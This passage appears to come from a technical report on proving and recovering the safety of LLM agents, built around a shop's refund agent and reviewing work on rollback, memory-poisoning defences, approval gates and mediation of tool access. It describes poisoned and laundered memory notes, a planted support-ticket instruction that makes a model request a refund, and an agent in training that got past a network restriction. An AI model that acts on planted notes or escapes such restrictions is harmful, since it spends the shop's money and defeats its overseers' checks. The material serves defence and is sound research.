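| Refund | compensable | ask for the money back or charge the customer |
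| Email, or a search query sent to an outside company | irreversible | send a correction, at most |

Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that compensation doesn't erase the original action and can also fail. For instance, deleting the record of a sent email doesn't retract the email.

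Restoring too much state can be worse than restoring too little. Suppose the code saves a checkpoint at 10:00, when the refund ledger for Anna's order is empty. The agent refunds 200 euros at 10:05, and after a crash at 10:10 the code restores the checkpoint, which empties the ledger. If the agent then refunds another 200 euros, the shop has paid 400, even though every step satisfied the verified rule that the ledger's total must not exceed 200. The checkpoint must therefore exclude the ledger and any budget that limits harmful actions, such as the one in LoopHarness.

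### Holding effects back until the whole task is checked

An effect is easy to cancel before it happens. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this by treating a whole task as one transaction. The software sits where the agent's tool requests reach the orchestration code. File changes go into a shadow copy that only the agent can see, while emails, payments and other outside effects wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one.

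When the task ends, Cordon checks the changes, the waiting effects and the recorded connections together. If they pass, it makes the file changes real and releases the outbox. If they fail, it discards both. In symbols, a transaction T may commit only under three conditions:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Here E is the set of outside effects, which must still be pending. W and D are the writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to reverse.

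Checking the whole task catches problems that no single step reveals. In one example, an agent investigating a system failure reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the team's chat. Each step is normal, but the message may contain the key. In another, a clean-up command stays inside its permitted folder but would delete far too many files. Cordon discards all the pending deletions because their number exceeds a set limit.

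Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows, which combined nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Simplified versions of the existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, but the test favours it because Cordon's rules define what counts as a violation. On ordinary tasks from two public benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

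Cordon also worked well for local rollback. In 15 trials with scripted failures, it restored the files in about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue every time. Restoring files with Git, the usual version-control program, left a median of 73 differences behind, and the agent could never continue. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 of the 15 trials. It failed when the scripted error had changed file permissions, which Git doesn't fully track.

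Cordon's rules are a contract for the software, but Chen and colleagues don't prove that the software follows them. The simplest part, that no outside effect happens before the check, looks provable under the havoc assumption because it concerns only the order of events in ordinary code. The proof would need complete mediation. Cordon can't undo what an unsupported plugin does, so it either blocks the plugin or records that the effect escaped.

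The outbox also creates a practical problem for a shop. While a refund waits there, the agent can't find out whether the bank will accept it, so it has to write "we have refunded 180 euros" before the refund has happened. Once Cordon releases the refund and the email, the bank may reject the refund after the email has gone. Cordon can apply file changes all at once, but it can't do the same with actions at a bank and an email provider.

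### When a rollback is possible but makes no sense

In some tasks, an agent can't delay every action until the end. It may have to send an email and use the reply, and if an earlier step then turns out to be wrong, the software has to determine how far back to go. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that proposes meeting times in its first step and sends invitations in its second. If the first step turns out to have used an outdated calendar, the software can easily restore the state before that step and repeat it, but the invitations already sent may name a time that isn't on the new list.

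DART, their recovery program, allows a partial rollback only to a point that meets four conditions:

- The program can identify exactly one failed piece of work.
- That piece of work had reached a complete hand-over at this point.
- Repeating the work from there doesn't reopen unrelated work.
- The rules on outside effects permit going back past this point.

It then checks whether any later step that has finished used output the rollback would remove. If so, it rejects that rollback point and tries others. In the refund agent, this would stop the code from redoing the policy search while leaving in place an email that promised Anna 180 euros under the old policy.

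Yang and colleagues prove that software that allows every mechanically possible rollback will produce invalid runs in settings like these. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, since the invitations are already an example. DART recovered correctly in all their test cases of this kind, which covered three domains, and an audit of five domains found no unsafe rollbacks that DART had allowed.

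Two conditions limit how much this helps the shop. People have to write and review the possible rollback points and the rules on effects in advance. The failure must also be detectable through an error message, a timeout or a broken rule, and a poisoned note produces none of these.

If no rollback point qualifies, DART repeats the whole task, which Yang and colleagues describe as always safe but wasteful. It isn't safe for the refund agent, which could pay Anna twice if it had already made the payment, unless the payment system recognises the second request as a duplicate.

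### A timeout doesn't reveal whether the payment happened

Suppose the agent sends a bank a refund request and has no answer after 30 seconds. The request may never have arrived, the bank may have paid without its confirmation getting through, or the request may still be waiting in the bank's queue.

Asking the bank helps less than one might expect. Assume that its answers are up to date and that it pays or drops every request within five minutes:

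| Time | Observation | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:30 | no answer | never arrived, paid, or still waiting |
| 12:01 | bank reports no refund | never arrived or dropped, or still waiting |
| 12:06 | bank reports no refund | never arrived or dropped |

Sending the refund again at 12:01 could pay Anna twice, even though the bank has truthfully reported that it made no payment. Resending it at 12:06 is safe, but without the five-minute promise there might never be a safe time to resend it.

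An idempotency key lets the agent retry at once instead of waiting. The key is an identifier attached to the request, and the bank ignores any further request with the same key until the key expires. The orchestration code should create the key from the order and the intended refund, because if the language model made up a new key for each attempt, the bank would treat every retry as a new payment.

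Zhu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a procedure. The code keeps the set B of all states that fit everything observed so far. After an action a with result o, the new set is

B′ = { f(s, a) : s ∈ B and obs(s, a) = o }

where f gives the next state and obs gives the result that the agent would see. The code permits an action only if it adds no violation in any state in B, including the effects of requests that are still waiting. A one-in-a-million chance of paying twice is enough to block a retry. It declares the task complete only if the goal holds in every state in B and no waiting request can undo it.

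They prove that if the true starting state is in B and the bank behaves as described, the true state always stays in B. A permitted action therefore never adds a violation of the kinds the code checks. The proof is a short induction, and the result depends mainly on the assumption about the bank. The description of the bank has to list every possible delay and outcome, including those of future attempts, which is far more than a payment company normally publishes. The current program also handles at most 12 operations.

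In 37 simulated cases, a planner that looked several steps ahead and three simpler strategies, including a fixed set of rules, each completed 28 tasks with a certificate. The planner incurred 188 units of simulated fees, compared with 192 for the fixed rules, but needed 9.5 seconds of computing in total, compared with 0.14. All four strategies also reached the goal in two more cases without earning a certificate. In one, the equivalent of the refund had happened, but no available query could confirm it. In the other, the action broke a rule because it took effect after its authorization had expired.

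For the shop, the permitted set P must therefore include "payment unresolved, staff informed". A proof that every interrupted refund ends either paid or unpaid would need promises from the bank.

### Why deleting the poisoned note isn't enough

The shop controls all of the agent's memory, unlike payments, but deleting a false note may not repair the memory, because the agent bases later notes on earlier ones. The planted passage caused the agent to write that Boris has standing approval. A nightly summary then listed "customers with standing approval: Anna, Boris", and a week later the agent noted that it "refunded Boris as usual". Deleting the first note leaves the other two, and neither contains any of the attacker's words.

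Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering and describes three ways it can happen. The agent can rewrite hostile text in its own words. A trusted tool can return hostile text that somebody fed into it. Or an attacker can plant several notes that appear to confirm one another. A filter for suspicious content then finds nothing, and a record of which note came from which may no longer link the text to its source.

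Louck's system, TMA-NM, limits what such notes can do without trying to find them. A note's origin determines whether it may cause an action, and the code records whether text came from the user, a trusted tool, the agent or an outside source. Text from outside can't justify a payment or any other action with consequences. Notes and tool outputs derived from it inherit this restriction, as the label rules for retrieved text would require.

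A restricted note can still contribute to an action if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value in question, such as the account to be paid, or if the user approves that exact action with a single-use token. Under the first condition, Boris's standing approval would need support from, for example, the shop's customer database and a separate record kept by its accountants. Ten copies of the note would not count as confirmation.

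### What the machine-checked theorem covers

Louck wrote a formal model in TLA⁺, a language for describing transition systems, and ran a model checker on it. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. The checker established three results:

1. If the decision depends on a note's content, or on a link that rewriting can remove, some run lets outside text cause an action.
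2. The same happens if the code doesn't record the origin when it writes the note.
3. With the recorded origin and the two exceptions above, no such run exists in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

To go beyond three slots, Louck also checked an inductive invariant. Every possible step from a state that satisfies the invariant leads to another state that satisfies it, even if the system can't reach the starting state. The checker verified this for the small model. The argument that the number of slots and sessions makes no difference is convincing, but Louck made it by hand.

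The third result is less surprising than it sounds, because the formal model's rule for permitting an action is the same condition as the security property. Every permitted action therefore satisfies the property by construction. The limit of 12 tool calls had a similar proof. This doesn't make either guarantee worthless, but it means that the assumptions need more attention than the theorem.

Louck explicitly assumes that every origin label is correct and suggests signed or authenticated connections to enforce this. As with FIDES, the shop can't treat "user" as a trusted origin.

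The formal model also assumes that rewriting a note changes its text but not its origin. A real agent reads several notes and writes a new one, so the code has to decide which origins the new note inherits. TMA-NM gives a tool's output the least trusted origin among its inputs. But a language model can assemble an account number from fragments in its input, and Louck acknowledges that tracing such a value remains unsolved. The safest choice is to label a note like any other output of the language model, which would restrict nearly every note that the refund agent writes.

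In tests with eight language models, 84% of direct attacks and 68% of laundering attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. Tracking which note came from which stopped the direct attacks but let through 47% of the laundering attacks. No attack succeeded against TMA-NM, and the agent still carried out every legitimate action that two trusted sources confirmed. Louck reimplemented the competing defences for this comparison from their published designs.

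The two-source rule can fail when an attacker controls two independent trusted sources. In that case, 67% of simulated attacks succeeded. None succeeded when both sources belonged to the same organisation, because TMA-NM counts them as one. The rule also delays legitimate actions that lack two confirmations, because a person has to approve them first.

Under TMA-NM, even a memory full of poisoned notes can't cause a payment, so the agent needs no recovery to preserve that property. But the notes remain in memory and can still affect what the agent tells customers.

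### True notes that are no longer valid

Some harmful notes come from a legitimate source. In July the shop's manager told the agent that customers had 30 days to return a kettle, and in September changed this to 14. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) examined how five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) handle notes like the one from July. Many such systems mark an outdated note as invalid but keep it, which is useful for audits.

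The researchers stored an old policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question and gave the results to a language model, which had to choose a safe or an unsafe action. In one scenario, the old policy let one reviewer approve a software release and the new one forbade it. The researchers used nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials for each combination of scenario and model.

No system enforced the change in every case. Some never recorded that the old policy was invalid. Zep recorded it but didn't pass this on to the application. Others passed it on but still returned the old policy. Two systems returned both policies and ranked the old one higher in every scenario, and agents using them took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. One of the two, mem0, behaved this way only after the researchers changed a setting. By default, it withheld the old policy if someone had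 marked it as expired.

Checks on origin don't help here, because the shop itself wrote the old policy. Shen and colleagues make this point about TMA-NM and about SMSR, which cryptographically signs each note when it enters memory. A valid signature shows that an authorized writer stored the note, but not that the policy is still in force.

Their remedy is a program between the agent and its memory that checks whether notes are valid each time the agent reads them. It removes notes that carry a visible mark or contradict their replacement. If the memory system hides the mark and the two notes don't plainly conflict, the program cannot tell that the old note is invalid.

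Checkpoints make this problem worse. Restoring the agent's memory from an August checkpoint removes a note that an attacker planted in September, but it also brings back the 30-day policy. The shop has to reapply every legitimate change made since August before the agent answers anyone.

### How well clean-up works

PurgeBench is a benchmark for cleaning a memory after an attack. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, describes its score as

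RC = HM(ER, UR) × RR

where HM is the harmonic mean. ER measures how much of the poison the clean-up removes, UR how much useful memory it keeps, and RR how well the memory resists the poison's return. Doing nothing scores 0 because ER is 0, and deleting everything scores 0 because UR is 0.

If a procedure removed 80% of the poison and kept 90% of the useful notes, the harmonic mean would be 0.85, and multiplying that by an RR of 0.75 would give a score of 0.64. A score of 0.64 therefore doesn't mean that 64% of the memory recovered.

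The best of seven procedures, each tested on 30 planted notes of five kinds, scored 0.64 by deleting every note from an untrusted source. This removed direct instructions, laundered notes, dormant notes that wait for a trigger, and false procedures. The procedure could find the laundered notes only because the memory still recorded their original source. Software that looks for suspicious content scored 0.036, close to doing nothing, because the planted notes read like ordinary facts.

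The only automatic procedures that worked against the fifth kind also destroy useful memory. The hostile instruction is part of a genuine note from a trusted source, such as "Boris bought a kettle in May and doesn't need to show a receipt". Removing the instruction by deleting the note also deletes the record of the purchase. Munirathinam's own tool sets such notes aside for a person to read.

Munirathinam developed both the benchmark and the memory format that makes deletion by source possible, and the test is small, with only 30 notes. The score is also a measurement, not a proof, so it doesn't provide the "provable state recovery rates" that Mishra and colleagues asked for. Little other work seems to address the question. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on agents with lasting memory, finds far more about storing and retrieving information than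 about repairing it, and calls rollback the rarest capability.

### A memory repair that the shop could prove

The pieces above suggest one kind of repair that could be proved correct. The code keeps a permanent log of every note and its origin, which the agent can never edit. After an attack, the code rebuilds the memory from empty by going through the log in order. It copies each note that depends only on trusted text, applies any later staff changes or withdrawals, and skips everything else. New summaries come only from the copied notes.

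Convergence is then easy to prove, because rebuilding memory from a log with N entries takes N steps. If the summaries use only trusted text, so does the rebuilt memory, and changing the attacker's text can't change it. Closure requires the code to apply the same rule to every new note, or to keep notes from outside text in a separate store that can't influence payments.

The rebuilt memory has lost everything the agent learned from customers' messages, including that Anna's second kettle also arrived broken. The proof also covers only attacks that came through correctly labelled text. If staff imported the hostile reviews as trusted text, the rebuilding copies their malicious content into the new memory. The shop would then have to find the mistaken import, correct its label and run the procedure again, and no theorem bounds how long it will take to find the mistake.

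### Restoring the state and finishing the task

Even with a clean memory and a correct ledger, the agent has to work out which steps remain before Anna gets her refund, and language models may be poor at this. Zhu and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, on the same kind of interrupted tasks as in their simulated cases. Ordinary code checked every proposed action and blocked the unsafe ones. In one condition the models saw all the available evidence, and in the other they also saw the planner's recommended action.

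| | Evidence only | With the planner's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with a certificate | 9 of 58 | 30 of 58 |
| Actions proposed | 399 | 272 |
| Unsafe proposals blocked | 317 | 123 |
| False claims that the task was complete | 218 | 76 |

No action that the check allowed caused a new violation in either condition. But with evidence alone, the models mostly kept proposing actions that the code refused. They carried out only 34 actions in 58 attempts, and four of their nine completed tasks had needed no action. Counting only violations would have made the two conditions look equally good.

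Larger models would probably do better, and these were limited to 96 tokens per reply and eight proposals per task. The planner's advice also relied on a complete description of how each simulated service could behave. Even so, the fixed rules completed 28 of 37 tasks without any language model. Eight of those 37 tasks weren't given to the models, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the shop should leave recovery from interrupted payments to ordinary code.

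The code can also count recovery attempts, as it counts passes through the loop, and hand the case to staff when the attempts run out. The rules in Zhu and colleagues' simulation handed over 6 of the 37 cases. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a handover list the original requests, the effects known to have happened, the effects still in doubt, and the remaining work. A staff member who reads only "refund failed" may well pay Anna again while the first payment is still in the bank's queue.

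## Connecting the proof to the running system

If a staff member pays Anna a second time, no theorem about the agent becomes false, because the theorems describe a formal model and the staff aren't part of it. Much of the shop's software isn't part of it either. For the 200-euro limit, the trusted base (whatever must be correct but isn't proved) includes at least these links between the theorem and a real payment:

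| Link | What the proof assumes | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The formula forbids what the shop wants to forbid | Give it runs that it should reject, such as 11 refunds of 200 euros |
| Formal model | The bank behaves only in the ways described | Send awkward requests to the bank's test system |
| Code | The running code makes the same decisions as the formal model | Run both on the same random inputs and compare |
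| Compiler | The translated program behaves like its source | Compile random programs with two compilers and compare the results |
| Parser | Damaged text never becomes a valid action, and the amount checked is the amount paid | Send it damaged text and look for payments |
| Tools | Each tool has only the effects in its description | Run it in isolation and record every file change and connection |
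| Operating system | A ledger entry reported as saved survives a crash | Kill the program during a payment and read the ledger after the restart |
| Network | Nothing reaches the bank without passing the check | Try to connect from a tool that skips the check |

A failed test shows that an assumption is false, but a passed test is only evidence that it is true.

### Where verified software has failed

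*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers, some returned wrong results to clients, and some invalidated the guarantees the proofs were supposed to give.

These bugs were all at the boundary between proved and unproved parts, according to the paper as quoted in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Faria, 2017), a message to a system safety mailing list. They were in the specification, in auxiliary tools, and in the shim layer, which is the ordinary code that connects the proved part to the operating system and network. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the proved protocols and found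 none. Known bugs in unverified distributed systems showed a very different pattern.

This is good evidence that proof works on the part it covers. Jones (2017), in a reply with the same title, objected that the comparison should be with systems checked by other methods. A buyer wants to know which method gives the most reliable software for the same resources, and a comparison with unverified systems doesn't show that.

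The specification bugs matter for the shop too. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, points out that a specification may guarantee too little or too much. One example is whether it guarantees that a request takes effect at most once. Without that guarantee, Anna could receive her refund twice.

CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like its source. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, reviewed its known problems and found none in the proved parts. They estimate that its releases have many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. Most of the bugs were in the last step, where unproved code expands the chosen machine instructions and writes them out as text. In one variant of the compiler, this code wrote "and" where the proved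 part had chosen "nand", which gives the opposite result. The developers found this by compiling random programs.

Other bugs were in the specification, which omitted the fact that certain instructions overwrite certain registers, the processor's small storage slots. This apparently did no harm, because the compiler kept nothing important in those registers. But if a programmer had added one common optimisation for the affected processors, the compiler would have produced wrong programs while every proof still succeeded. A mistake in the description of an agent's tool could likewise stay harmless until somebody changes the code that uses the tool.

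Monniaux and Boulmé found ordinary causes for most of the bugs. Writing the output code was tedious, there were many cases, and programmers had to keep two files consistent by hand. Their remedy is to test every case systematically. They also observe that academics give much attention to risks that had produced no bugs here, such as the tool that turns proved definitions into runnable code. The proof checker, Rocq (then called Coq), has had about one critical bug a year, but such a bug would matter only if someone triggered it by accident in an important proof and didn't notice.

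Proofs of two separate programs may also fail to combine into one. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, lead designer of the verified operating-system kernel seL4, who argued that CompCert would not complete his kernel's chain of proof. The two projects use different logics and may assume different meanings for the same C code. Heiser prefers to compile the kernel with an ordinary compiler and check the compiled code against the source.

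### An approval that doesn't stop the action

Suppose the shop requires a staff member to approve every refund and relies on the approval function in its agent framework, the library that runs the loop. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether such functions work in six widely used open-source frameworks. The tests replaced the language model with fixed scripts, so the results depend only on the frameworks.

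The agent may request two actions at once, such as a refund and an email telling Anna that her money is on its way. The framework pauses the refund for approval but sends the email, so Anna receives it even if the staff member then rejects the refund. All five frameworks that ask for approval before an action had this fault. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for feedback only afterwards.

Other stop functions also failed. In every framework, some actions still took effect after the code had cancelled the run. In the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, an action taken just before the pause could happen again after approval, so the shop could issue a second refund.

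Khan then generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to see which actions take effect while the workflow is paused for approval. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the approval request in the same step did. None of the 363 actions that came after the request on its own branch did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step. The shop should put the approval request directly before each action that needs it, because a request on a parallel branch does not stop actions in the same step.

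With live language models, an action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs on LangGraph. The test put the approval request and the action on parallel branches, so the action was bound to take effect during the pause whenever the model requested it together with another call. The result therefore mainly shows how often the models made such requests, which ranged from 0% of runs for a DeepSeek model to 44% for GPT-4o. Khan chose the three tasks because they tend to produce such requests.

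On a public customer-service benchmark, GPT-4o and a Claude model produced 71 batches of tool calls that contained a sensitive action, and none of these also contained a harmless lookup. GPT-4o put two or more sensitive actions together in 9 of its 52 batches. The fault is therefore probably uncommon in ordinary use, at least with these older models, but an attacker can provoke it. When a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs.

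### Comparing the code with the formal model

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must authorize each action before the agent's tools perform it. It holds an action until someone approves or rejects it, and keeps blocking the action after a rejection. It also blocks repeats of actions it has already released and everything from a cancelled run. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with SoundGate, no action took effect during the pause. In a small test on ordinary customer-service tasks, it released all 20 legitimate actions and added about a millisecond to each.

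Khan proved the safety rules for a formal model of SoundGate's decisions, with any number of runs and actions. The deployed program is written in Rust, and nobody has proved that it refines this formal model. Khan tested the connection instead:

1. A generator produced 200,000 random sequences of requests, decisions and cancellations, 12 million operations in all.
2. The test gave each operation to both the deployed code and an executable copy of the formal model.
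3. After every operation, it compared their answers and their stored states.

The two never differed. Using the 3/n rule, Khan puts the chance of a difference below 1 in 4 million per operation. This assumes the operations are independent, but operations in the same sequence affect one another. Counting whole sequences is safer and gives an upper bound of 3/200,000, or 0.0015%, per sequence. Both bounds apply only to sequences like those the generator produces.

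Khan checked every combination of state and operation for a small case instead of sampling. With two runs and two action identifiers, SoundGate has 729 reachable states, and 20 operations are possible in each. The code and the formal model agreed on all 14,580 combinations.

A comparison that never fails could be too weak to detect faults, so Khan planted five in the code. The exhaustive comparison caught four. The fifth could matter only when a decision and a cancellation arrived at the same moment, and a tool that tries every order of such events caught it. Khan also sent SoundGate 180,000 malformed messages, and none caused it to release an action.

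The work also uncovered real bugs. In one, a held action was released if it was resubmitted with approval switched off, and a later approval could release it again. Khan counts two such bugs but names a different pair elsewhere in the paper, so there may have been more than two.

The shop could run the same kind of comparison between its ledger code and the simple system that stores only a total. This would catch a programming mistake in the ledger, but not a mistake that both versions share. If both accept a refund of −1,000 euros, the comparison will show no difference.

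### A mistake that the tests shared

Dubray checked his restaurant's payment software against a formal model and also ran it with an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's service. The main procedure passed, even when messages got lost or a customer paid while staff were cancelling. The audit found seven gaps in the handling of failures, and runs with the emulator reproduced three of them. However, the same author produced both the emulator and the payment software with the same family of language models, so both reflected the same understanding of the service.

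Dubray then used the payment company's own test system to create a payment and send a second request with the same idempotency key. The system reported a duplicate, as expected, but the identifier of the existing payment was not where the software looked for it in the reply. The software therefore didn't detect the duplicate, and its procedure for handling duplicates could never run. The emulator put the identifier where the software looked, so tests with the emulator could not have revealed the mistake.

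The mistake happened to prevent one of the seven gaps, in which the software could lose track of a charge while handling a duplicate. The unrecognised reply went to the general error handler, which leaves a note for a later clean-up. But a successful payment could now stay unconfirmed for longer, and a last-resort cancellation could interrupt an unrelated payment. Dubray adds that the test system is not the live service and that the reply format may depend on the version.

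Another assumption concerned which restaurant staff may give refunds. An early version of the repair issued refunds automatically, which would in effect have let every employee give them. The model checker couldn't catch this because the formal model didn't include the rule about who may give refunds. Dubray, as the owner, had to supply that rule.

The earlier argument that the refund agent can safely retry with an idempotency key depends on the same kind of assumption about the bank. Before relying on that assumption, the shop should send the same refund twice to the bank's test system and read the reply. It should repeat the test whenever the bank changes its interface.

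### Keeping every action behind the check

For agents, complete mediation is probably the assumption most likely to fail. The shop can test a compiler or parser once for each version, but complete mediation must hold for every path from the agent to the outside world, and each new tool may add a path. If a developer adds a tool that sends gift vouchers and forgets to connect it to the check, the theorem about refunds is still true, but the agent can give away any amount in vouchers.

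Khan describes several ways to prevent this. The simplest is a convention that developers wrap every tool in about 20 lines of code that request permission from SoundGate. A program can search the source for unwrapped calls, but it misses calls chosen at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries. If a developer forgets a wrapper and the search misses it, the tool still works normally, so nobody notices.

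A stronger method is to have the operating system block every network connection from the tools except the one to SoundGate. The voucher tool then can't reach the voucher company, and the shop sees an error the first time the agent uses the tool. Khan ran the five Python frameworks under this restriction, and the operating system refused the connection from an unwrapped tool.

Blocking the network doesn't stop a tool from writing to a shared file that another program acts on. Khan tested three such channels: files, local connections between programs, and shared memory. An unrestricted tool could use all three until Khan blocked them with further operating-system restrictions.

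With these restrictions, the guarantee depends less on developers remembering a rule and more on the operating system and its configuration, which can also fail. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents in training had got past a network restriction. The shop should therefore test its restrictions after every change to them. It should also give the bank's password only to the code that checks refunds, so that connecting to the bank isn't enough to make a payment.

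### Estimates from the agent's own logs

Some quantities, such as how often the agent resolves a request, have no theorem to connect to the running system. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) estimates such quantities while the agent runs. This is a form of runtime verification, which analyses actual runs instead of all possible runs.

Developers define a short list of states, such as "file read" and "request resolved", and a list of actions. The agent's code sends each step to AgentGuard, which counts how often an action in one state leads to each possible next state. AgentGuard uses these frequencies as the probabilities in a Markov decision process, a model that separates the agent's choices from their uncertain results. The model checker Storm then calculates quantities such as the probability of reaching a given state or the expected number of steps. AgentGuard can raise an alarm if a result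 crosses a threshold.

Suppose that after reading a customer's file, the agent either searches for the policy or answers at once. In the logs, searching leads to a resolved request 90% of the time and answering at once 60% of the time. Storm can compute a maximum probability of 90%, if the agent always makes the better choice, and a minimum of 60%, if it always makes the worse one. If the agent searches half the time, the true rate is 75%. Koohestani treats the maximum as a prediction of success, which is too optimistic. For a bad event, such as a refund to the wrong person, the maximum is the conservative estimate.

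Storm's calculation is exact for the learned process, but that process may not match the agent. If searching led to a resolved request in 90 of 100 logged cases, the true rate could easily be 85%. An event that never appears in the logs gets a probability of zero, however easily an attacker could cause it. Koohestani acknowledges that runtime verification can't prove anything about paths it hasn't observed.

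AgentGuard's estimates also depend on the choice of states. If the states don't record whether the agent has retrieved a hostile passage, the estimates average over attacked and ordinary requests. AgentGuard is only a proof of concept, applied to an agent that repairs programs, and the paper doesn't report whether the estimates matched later runs. It seems more useful as an alarm for loops and rising costs than as a safety guarantee.

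### Which guarantees survive a change

The shop will keep changing its agent after the first proof. Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 people about their use of deductive proof and found that keeping proofs valid as software changes is a major barrier with no mature solution. Dubray's repair shows why the proof has to be redone. It removed the original failures, but when he ran the model checker on the repaired version, he found that it could still record a partial payment as payment in full.

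Agents have one advantage here because proofs about the orchestration code assume little or nothing about the language model and the corpus, which a team will probably change often. However, a new language model may format its tool requests differently, and the team then has to edit the parser, which is part of the orchestration code.

In the table, "yes" means the guarantee still holds without new work if the rest of the trusted base hasn't changed. "Prove again" includes repeating any tests that compare the code with the formal model.

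| Guarantee | New language model | Changed corpus | Added tool | Edited orchestration code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 36 model calls per request | yes | yes | only if the tool doesn't call a language model itself | prove again |
| At most 200 euros refunded per order | yes | yes | only if the tool can't pay or passes through the same check | prove again |
| Untrusted text can't choose an email's recipient | yes | only if new documents have correct labels | only if the code labels the tool's output and checks its calls | prove again |
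| Rebuilt memory contains only trusted text | yes | only if new documents have correct labels | only if the code labels the tool's output | prove again |
| One corrupted passage can't change a certified answer | compute again | compute again, and check that the limit of one passage still holds | yes, if searches and prompts stay the same | compute again if searches, prompts or voting change |
| Probability bound for one exact prompt | compute again | compute again if a retrieved passage changes | compute again if the prompt mentions the tool | compute again if the prompt or sampling changes |
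| Failure rate from tests, calibration or logs | measure again | measure again | measure again | measure again |

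## Adding up partial guarantees and judging a claim

The shop now has several kinds of guarantees, and its manager wants to know how much money the agent could lose by paying refunds it shouldn't. The manager can work this out only by combining a few of them.

### One claim from three kinds of evidence

Take only the requests that one search can settle. The agent asks whether the policy covers the damage, votes over five passages, and pays if the answer is yes. The shop has three results:

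- **A theorem.** If the trusted base is correct, no order receives more than 200 euros.
- **A certificate.** If the vote is at least 4 to 1 and an attacker controls at most one passage, the attack did not change the answer.
- **A test.** In 3,000 runs without an attack, the agent gave no wrong answer, so the shop is 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%.

A certified answer is wrong only if the agent would also have been wrong without the attack. The error rate from testing therefore applies to attacked requests too, and at most 0.1% of all requests get a wrong answer that was certified. The code sends uncertified requests to staff. If 40% of requests get a certificate, up to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25% of the certified answers could be wrong.

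The theorem limits the cost of each mistake. With 10,000 requests a day, each about a different order, the expected loss is at most 10,000 × 0.001 × 200 = 2,000 euros a day.

That figure assumes the requests resemble the tests. If an attacker sends only questions the agent gets wrong, only the theorem still applies, and it allows a loss of 10,000 × 200 = 2 million euros.

The sum also leaves out the probability that the trusted base is wrong and the probability that an attacker controls two passages. Nobody has measured how often a developer connects a new tool without the check, and that rate can't be derived from the theorem. The shop should state as conditions of its claim that the trusted base is correct and that an attacker controls at most one passage, because omitting these conditions treats them as certain.

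### Many steps and many requests

Suppose instead that the shop knows only that each step of the loop fails with probability at most 0.1%. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The probability of any failure over 12 steps is therefore at most 1.2%, whether or not the failures are independent. Independence would lower this bound only slightly, to 1 − 0.999¹² = 1.19%.

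Over 1,000 requests the sum is 12, which is useless as a bound on a probability because no probability exceeds 1. It still bounds the average number of failures, so the shop should expect no more than 12. To keep the chance of any failure below 5%, each of the 12,000 steps would need a failure probability of about 0.0004%. Showing that would take about 720,000 tests without a failure.

Doubts about the tests add up in the same way. If the shop tests 12 components separately, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 60%. To have 95% confidence in all 12 bounds together, the shop needs about 5,500 clean tests per component instead of 3,000.

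Redundancy can reduce risk much faster, but only if the components fail independently. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard calculation: if two redundant components fail independently, each at most once in n cases, both fail together at most once in n² cases. Two independent checkers that each miss 1% of bad refunds would together miss 0.01%. If both use the same language model, they may miss the same refunds, so the only miss rate that can safely be claimed is still 1%.

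### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component needs from its surroundings and what it provides in return. For example, the refund code assumes that every amount is positive and guarantees that no order receives more than 200 euros. The parser guarantees that every amount is positive, so an engineer can verify the two components separately and combine the results. If the parser lets through a refund of −1,000 euros, the 200-euro limit is no longer guaranteed.

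*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of assume-guarantee reasoning for agents in which each guarantee holds only with some probability. Each component needs a stated assumption, a guarantee that satisfies the next component's assumption, and an estimate of how often the guarantee holds. Each component also needs a monitor and a fallback for when the guarantee fails.

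Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a robot in a care home. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies. The second uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in its current surroundings, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third limits speed and force as the robot moves. They argue that no single layer can do all three jobs, because the necessary information becomes available at different times.

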